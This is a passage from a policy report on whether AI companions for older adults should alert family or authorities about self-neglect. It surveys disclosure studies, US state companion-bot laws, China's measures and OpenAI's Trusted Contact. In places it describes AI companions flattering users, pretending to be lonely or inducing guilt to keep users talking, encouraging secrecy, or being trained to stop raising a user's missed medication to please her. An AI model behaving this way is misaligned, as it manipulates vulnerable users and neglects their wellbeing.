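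None of these stories involves a robot reporting a refusal, which is much less drastic than forcing medicine on a patient. Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's judgments depended on how ill the patient was and on whether the robot repeated a request or used force. But people may still judge a machine more strictly than a person when it leaves the decision to someone else. In later experiments on ending life support, summarised in AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less*, people accepted the machine's decision less than a human doctor's, even when the machine only gave advice.

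### People who already live with these controls

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who had used AI health assistants, memory training or companion chatbots. The researchers interviewed 31 of them, all with mild or moderate impairment, for 35 to 55 minutes each. For the other 14, most of whom had severe impairment, they interviewed a doctor or relative instead. They grouped the experiences that recurred across the interviews.

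Some features helped people think for themselves. One man who had lost his medicine found it after an app asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before. Other features were protective. They limited what the AI would say, brought in another person, cut long conversations short or warned about risks.

A 60-year-old man with mild impairment wanted to change the time of a reminder but couldn't do it himself, because the app required his family to confirm the change and asked for a second person's face. Another man complained that an AI kept telling him to consult his family about things he could decide alone. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. The doctors and relatives were much more positive about such checks, because the checks made somebody accountable.

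Almost everyone with mild impairment described some conflict of this kind, but complaints were rare among those with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues warn against reading this as satisfaction. These users may have adapted, had carers who handled the frustrating steps, or lost the ability to object. A company that used complaints to judge whether its controls were too strict could therefore receive fewer of them as its users' impairment worsened.

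### Sharing data with family and clinicians

In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 80 older adults who had used ARC, a voice assistant, at home for three days about sharing their data. Participants were generally more comfortable letting ARC use their data to personalise its support than sharing it with clinicians or care partners. Their answers varied with the type of information and who would receive it, so a single consent box for all sharing would suit few of them.

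In interviews for *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening* (2026), younger caregivers worried more about privacy than older people did. The paper links this to research showing that older Chinese adults tend to know less about digital privacy. Someone who doesn't object to sharing may therefore not know what the system would share.

*A Glimpse, Not a Gaze* (Li, Katsuragawa and Wallace, 2026) describes a planned study comparing parents over 65 with their adult children. Several times a day for ten days, both generations would report what they were doing and see an AI-drawn sketch of it. They would then say whether they would share that sketch and whether they would want a similar one from the other. The plan was published in June 2026 and has no results yet. Unlike a general survey, the study would show what people want to keep private at a particular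 moment.

### Whether users would hide their symptoms

The most direct evidence is one remark in Meng and colleagues' interviews. A 65-year-old man with mild impairment said that because of his system's recording notice, "I don't dare to say everything." A warning that the system might contact his family could have a stronger effect. Another man didn't understand a similar notice and just felt uneasy.

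People's reasons for confiding in chatbots also suggest that reporting would deter some of them. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, seven of whom also took part in two focus groups. Some told a chatbot things they kept from friends for fear of being a burden or being judged. If Mrs Hallam confides in her companion for the same reason, a call to her son would bring about what she was trying to avoid. In *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* (2025), a study of people caring for relatives with dementia, one participant expected a chatbot to protect their conversations as a therapist would.

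Other evidence suggests that many users would keep talking. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) found that almost all its participants shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and that most did nothing to protect their privacy. Thousands of older Koreans talk to CareCall, having agreed to a service that lets public workers play back the calls. But nobody has measured how much more they would say if the calls were private. A user who keeps confiding in a warm companion may also have forgotten that it can report her, and may feel betrayed when it does.

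#### Evidence from human care

Doctors and social workers have faced this problem for much longer. Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997), in *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances*, played 562 Californian teenagers a recording of a visit to a doctor. Depending on the version, the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. Of the teenagers who heard either promise, 46.5% said they would be willing to discuss subjects such as sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard neither. The exceptions had more effect on whether they would return to the doctor. Of those promised complete confidentiality, 72% said they would, compared with 62% of those told about exceptions.

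Lippy and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, surveyed more than 2,000 survivors in the United States. Over a third had at some point not sought help for fear that the person they told would have to report the abuse. This is stronger evidence of behaviour than the teenagers' predictions, because the survivors were describing what they had done. But a report can provoke a violent partner, so the survivors had much more to fear than Mrs Hallam does from a call to her son.

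#### How much silence would cancel the benefit

A companion that may tell a named contact about signs of self-neglect could help more people than a fully private one, even if fewer users mention those signs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 users are in serious self-neglect. If the companion keeps everything private, 60 of them mention a sign and 30% of those, or 18 people, get help. If it may tell a named contact, 50% of those who mention a sign get help. The second companion then helps more people as long as more than 36 users mention a sign, which is a drop in disclosure of less than 40%.

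If disclosure fell by about a sixth, as the teenagers' willingness did without a promise of confidentiality, 50 users would still mention a sign and 25 would get help. But the calculation leaves out other harm. Some users who are well might stop mentioning a low mood or drinking too much, and some might stop using the companion. The result also depends heavily on assuming that a call to a contact makes help more likely, which no trial of companions has tested.

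### From imagined cases to real behaviour

People's answers about imagined cases can be wrong in either direction. Norberg, Horne and Horne (2007), in *The Privacy Paradox*, asked students what personal information they would give to a company. When a market researcher asked for it some weeks later, they disclosed considerably more than they had said they would. Users who say in a survey that they would never confide in a companion that might report them might still confide in one.

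People's moral judgments about stories are also an uncertain guide to what they would do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) told one group of participants that a machine would give five mice a painful shock unless they pressed a button to shock a single mouse instead. Another group only imagined the choice. The shocks weren't real, but the first group didn't know that. In that group, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% who said they would in the second. Participants' answers to standard moral dilemmas did not predict what they did when facing the machine.

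Draper and Sorell acknowledge that using scenarios written to bring out conflicts almost certainly biased their results. Participants were judging what should happen to Louis, and might have felt differently about a robot reporting their own falls. The participants' agreement that somebody must be told after a serious fall is still fairly persuasive, because it appeared in every group and went against their usual preference for autonomy. Their views on slower dangers are harder to rely on, since none of the four scenarios involves someone who eats a little less each week.

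Draper and Sorell recommend giving each person a trial period with the robot, and perhaps another without it, before deciding what it may report and to whom. They would normally let the person veto sharing with particular people. Mrs Hallam's consent would be better informed if the companion asked for it after a month of conversations, when she knew what she tended to tell it, and showed her the message her son would receive.

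## What laws and company policies now require of companion systems

Lawmakers have so far written rules for companion systems mainly to prevent suicide and protect children. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve American states with such laws by 1 September. All twelve require companies to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer that user to crisis or mental health services. China also requires companies to contact someone in an emergency, and OpenAI offers a similar alert to users who opt in. A user who skipped their medication for years would probably not trigger any of these measures.

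### The state laws

Twelve states have enacted laws on AI companions. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Hawaii became the twelfth state when its governor signed the Hawaii State Legislature's *S.B. No. 3001* (2026) on 14 July. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) had already given the total as twelve in June, but it listed only eleven states.

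New York and California impose similar duties. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol for taking "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars a companion from talking to users unless its operator has a protocol for keeping content about suicide and self-harm away from them. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or mentions self-harm, the operator must refer them to a crisis service.

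The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) have similar core requirements. The table draws on the four texts and takes the dates and New York penalties from Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). 988 is the national phone line for people in a suicidal or mental health crisis.

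| State | In force | What the user expresses | Required response | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 line | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
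| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | Ideation or intent about suicide or self-harm | Refer the user to the 988 line, and intervene further if they continue | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm, "including eating disorders" | Refer the user to crisis resources | The state's Consumer Protection Act, which allows private lawsuits |

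None of the four laws requires a company to tell anyone else about an adult user. From July 2027, California requires companies to report each year to its Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued. Oregon and Washington require companies to publish that number. These counts would not change if a companion ignored a user's missed meals for a year.

### Whether slow self-neglect is self-harm

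The New York State Senate defines self-harm as "intentional self-injury", whether or not the person means to die, and Washington uses the same definition. In version A, Mrs Hallam skips her tablets to avoid nausea, accepting that this may damage her eyes but not aiming to harm them. If knowingly accepting an injury counted as intending it, as a lawyer could argue, smoking would also be self-harm, and a companion would have to refer smokers to a crisis service.

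In version B she intends to take the tablets, and in version C she may be unable to form any intention about them, so the definition fits her least well when she most needs help.

Washington's reference to eating disorders is hard to reconcile with its own definition of self-harm, because people with anorexia don't usually starve themselves to cause injury. Legal commentary on Mondaq concludes that companies should prepare for less conventional meanings of self-harm, including psychological harm. Even so, a 79-year-old woman who is eating less is more likely to have nausea, depression, dementia or too little money than anorexia. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) warns that companies may struggle to distinguish harmful remarks about food from harmless or health-related ones.

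California and Oregon don't define self-harm, so a court there could interpret it more widely, but the required response suggests that legislators had a mental health crisis in mind. If Mrs Hallam told her companion that she sometimes thinks of ending it all, each of the four laws would require it to refer her to a crisis service. A counsellor might help with her despair, but someone would still need to look at her tablets. The laws wouldn't require the companion to do anything if she said only that she had eaten toast again.

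Of the four laws, only Oregon's covers what happens after a referral. If the user keeps expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the companion must intervene further, in a way its operator has based on clinical best practice. Gluck points out that the law doesn't define this intervention. Colorado and Georgia also require escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis, according to Tobey and colleagues. A similar duty would suit version B, in which the warning sign is a repeated promise.

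Some services for older people may fall outside these laws. New York and Oregon cover only systems that ask unprompted questions about emotions or emotional topics, so a check-in call that asks only about meals and sleep might not be covered. Oregon also exempts software used solely to support care in a facility, and stand-alone devices that act as voice-activated assistants. California and Washington exempt such devices only if they don't sustain a relationship with the user or tend to produce an emotional response. A talking robot on Mrs Hallam's table could count as a companion in California but be exempt in Oregon.

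Companies must also obey state consumer protection laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under these laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, as ABC News reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). A state might bring a similar claim against a company that advertised its companion as looking after older people's health but trained it to drop the subject.

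### Protections that end at 18

Oregon and Washington also restrict the tactics a companion may use to keep a user talking, but only when the user is a minor. In Oregon, a company will have to take reasonable measures to stop its companion from pretending to be lonely or trying to make the user feel guilty when a minor wants to end a conversation. The law doesn't require this for adults such as Mrs Hallam.

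New York added its own rules for under-18s on 28 October 2026, effective 1 January. They prohibit companions from using flattery or encouraging secrecy or unhealthy behaviour. ABC News also reports Gluck's concern that several of the categories are vague, which makes it hard to tell ordinary conversation from prohibited behaviour. That problem would be worse with adults. A companion that tells Mrs Hallam she is right to enjoy her evenings could be flattering her or respecting her decision.

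California has the strictest alert requirement. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that a law signed in September will require companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law's risk assessment and independent audit requirements start in July 2027, according to CalMatters (2026).

A parent normally has legal authority over a child's care, so the alert goes to someone who can make decisions. Mrs Hallam's son has no such authority over her while she has capacity. A similar rule for adults would have to let users choose whether the company alerts anyone and, if so, whom.

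### China's duty to contact someone

China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. They exclude customer service and work assistants, and probably don't apply to companies operating from abroad.

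A Japanese law firm has published a full translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Under Article 12, a company must require each user to supply necessary information, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Article 13 then requires it to identify risks to users' safety promptly and respond to them:

- If a user shows extreme emotion, the company must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help.
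- If a user is clearly in an extreme state that threatens life or health, such as self-harm or suicide, the company must intervene and promptly tell the guardian or emergency contact.
- If a user is facing or has already suffered a major financial loss, the company must do the same.

#### What changed from the draft

The draft would have required companies to help older users set up an emergency contact and to notify that person promptly of any threat to the user's life, health or property, according to Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026). Companies would also have had to give these users access to psychological help or emergency rescue.

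Article 15 of the final measures is milder than the draft. It requires companies to guide older users in healthy use of the service, display prominent risk warnings, respond promptly to questions and requests for help, and protect users' legal rights. Older users can still have an emergency contact, because Articles 12 and 13 apply to users of any age. But the duty in Article 13 applies only when the user has clearly shown an extreme state, while a threat to health was enough to trigger the duty in the draft.

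The draft would also have required a human to take over when a user expressed an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, but the final text doesn't explicitly require this. The draft would have banned services from imitating an older user's relatives, whereas the final text bans virtual relatives only for minors. The measures therefore don't specifically prevent a company from offering Mrs Hallam a companion that speaks like her late husband. She might take her tablets because it asked her to, but she might also stop going out to see her friends.

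#### Whether missed meals or tablets would qualify

Article 13 lists self-harm and suicide only as examples, so other dangers can qualify. Latham & Watkins summarise the trigger as "life-threatening situations", but City-Yuwa's translation also includes threats to health. The difference matters for users with diabetes, who can lose their sight or a foot without being close to death.

Article 13 would very likely apply to a user who has eaten nothing for three days and is too weak to stand, or to one with type 1 diabetes who has stopped taking insulin, which can be fatal within days. It would not apply to a user who has had toast for supper four nights in a row. Mrs Hallam's missed tablets threaten her health, but so gradually that a company could hardly call her condition extreme on any particular evening. By the time Article 13 clearly applied, she might need an ambulance more urgently than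 a call to her son.

Before that point, the company would have to consider Article 16, which bars it from giving a user's conversation data to third parties unless the law provides otherwise or the user clearly agrees. It would probably need Mrs Hallam's explicit consent to tell her son what she had been eating, and her naming him at registration would hardly count as explicit consent.

Above the threshold, the user's consent seems to matter much less. Article 13 requires companies to protect users' privacy when responding to risks, but it has no exception for a user who understands the danger and objects to the call.

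#### The rule against pleasing users too much

Article 8 prohibits services from "excessively catering to users" in ways that make them emotionally dependent or addicted and damage their real relationships. Unlike the American rules on manipulative engagement, it protects adults as well as children. Article 10 also bars companies from aiming to replace users' social contact or make them addicted.

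Article 8 deals more directly than the four state laws with the problem of training a model to please its users. But the translations suggest that excessive catering breaks the rule only if it also causes dependence and harms relationships. If a company trained its companion to stop mentioning the tablets, a regulator could easily argue that this was catering to Mrs Hallam, but would struggle to prove both dependence and harm to her relationships if she still saw her son as often as before.

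A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers people's lives or health and harm results, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (roughly $15,000 to $30,000). A successful company could easily afford these fines, but regulators can also order it to stop the service, which would cost it far more.

The measures also require a safety assessment before launch, and again when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how the company identifies users in extreme states and how it protects older people. A regulator could use the assessment to ask about self-neglect before anyone is harmed.

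### How OpenAI's Trusted Contact works

OpenAI began introducing an optional alert for adults on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The user nominates one adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and must accept it within a week. If they decline, the user can nominate someone else.
3. Automated systems monitor the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
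4. If they detect it, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests how to begin.
5. Trained people review the situation, which OpenAI aims to complete in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app. It explains that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, encourages the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to talk about it. It includes no details or transcripts of the conversation.

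The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

Trusted Contact covers only self-harm. Mrs Hallam could nominate her son, but the feature would not notify him if she stopped eating, even if she wanted it to.

Much of the process would work well for self-neglect. A son who has accepted the role is more likely to respond than one whose mother only entered his name in a form. The warning gives her a chance to correct a mistake, for instance by explaining that she eats lunch next door. Human review could also prevent some false alarms, although a company would need enough reviewers to keep up.

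Other parts would need to change. Someone can reveal suicidal thoughts in a single message, but a reviewer could recognise Mrs Hallam's decline only by comparing conversations from many evenings. The reviewer would rarely need to decide within an hour, and could have the companion ask another question the next day.

The vague message might also fail. If her son learned only that there was some concern about her health, he might ring, hear her say she was fine and leave it there. He would know what to look for if he knew she had been eating very little. The company could ask Mrs Hallam in advance which facts it may share, so that he would learn about her meals but not what she had said about him.

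A single contact helps only if that person is available and trustworthy. Her son could be abroad, or he could be the person taking her money. John, the man in Ealing whose sister died before him, had no other known family to nominate. A companion used by people like him would need to offer as the contact a professional or service that has agreed to respond.

Users have the right to remove the contact, so someone who has just received the warning might do so before the reviewers finish. It is unclear whether that would stop the message. In version A it should. The question is harder when the user is suicidal or confused.

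### Whether companies should have to report to APS

A legislature could go further and require companion companies to report suspected self-neglect to Adult Protective Services, as many states already require of doctors. The best argument for this duty is that an isolated person may not regularly talk to anyone but the companion. The duty would also give companies a reason to look for signs of decline, since without it they might earn more by avoiding the subject.

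In Texas, where everyone has a duty to report suspected neglect, a company employee who read Mrs Hallam's conversations might already have to report her self-neglect. It is less clear whether the company would have to if only its software had processed them. That uncertainty could lead a company to stop its employees from reading worrying conversations, so that nobody there had reason to suspect neglect. Users would then lose the protection of human review.

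A duty on companies would also raise several practical problems:

- **Privacy.** A report would override Mrs Hallam's refusal in version A, and the duty could make other users less open about their health.
- **False reports.** If a company reported every alert at the rate in the earlier worked example, a single check of a million users would produce 65,000 reports, about 49,000 of them wrong. That one check would add about 4% to the reports that APS agencies nationwide receive in a year.
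- **Identity.** An investigator needs a name and an address, but a company may have only an email address. It would have to collect more information about every user in order to report a few of them.
- **Liability.** If a company could face a penalty for missing a case but not for a mistaken report, its safest course would be to report everyone who triggered an alert.

A legislature could reduce the last problem by protecting companies only when a trained person had reviewed the case and tried to speak to the user. It could also limit the duty to immediate danger, but the company should be asking for an ambulance then, so a duty that narrow would add little in cases of slow decline.

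Mandatory reporting therefore seems a poor way to deal with missed meals and medication, at least until companies can show that most of their alerts are correct. Requiring companies to publish how their companions respond would do less harm. States that already require this for suicidal users could extend the rule to users who seem to have stopped eating or taking medicine. Families could then compare products before buying one, and researchers could test whether the companions behave as their makers say.
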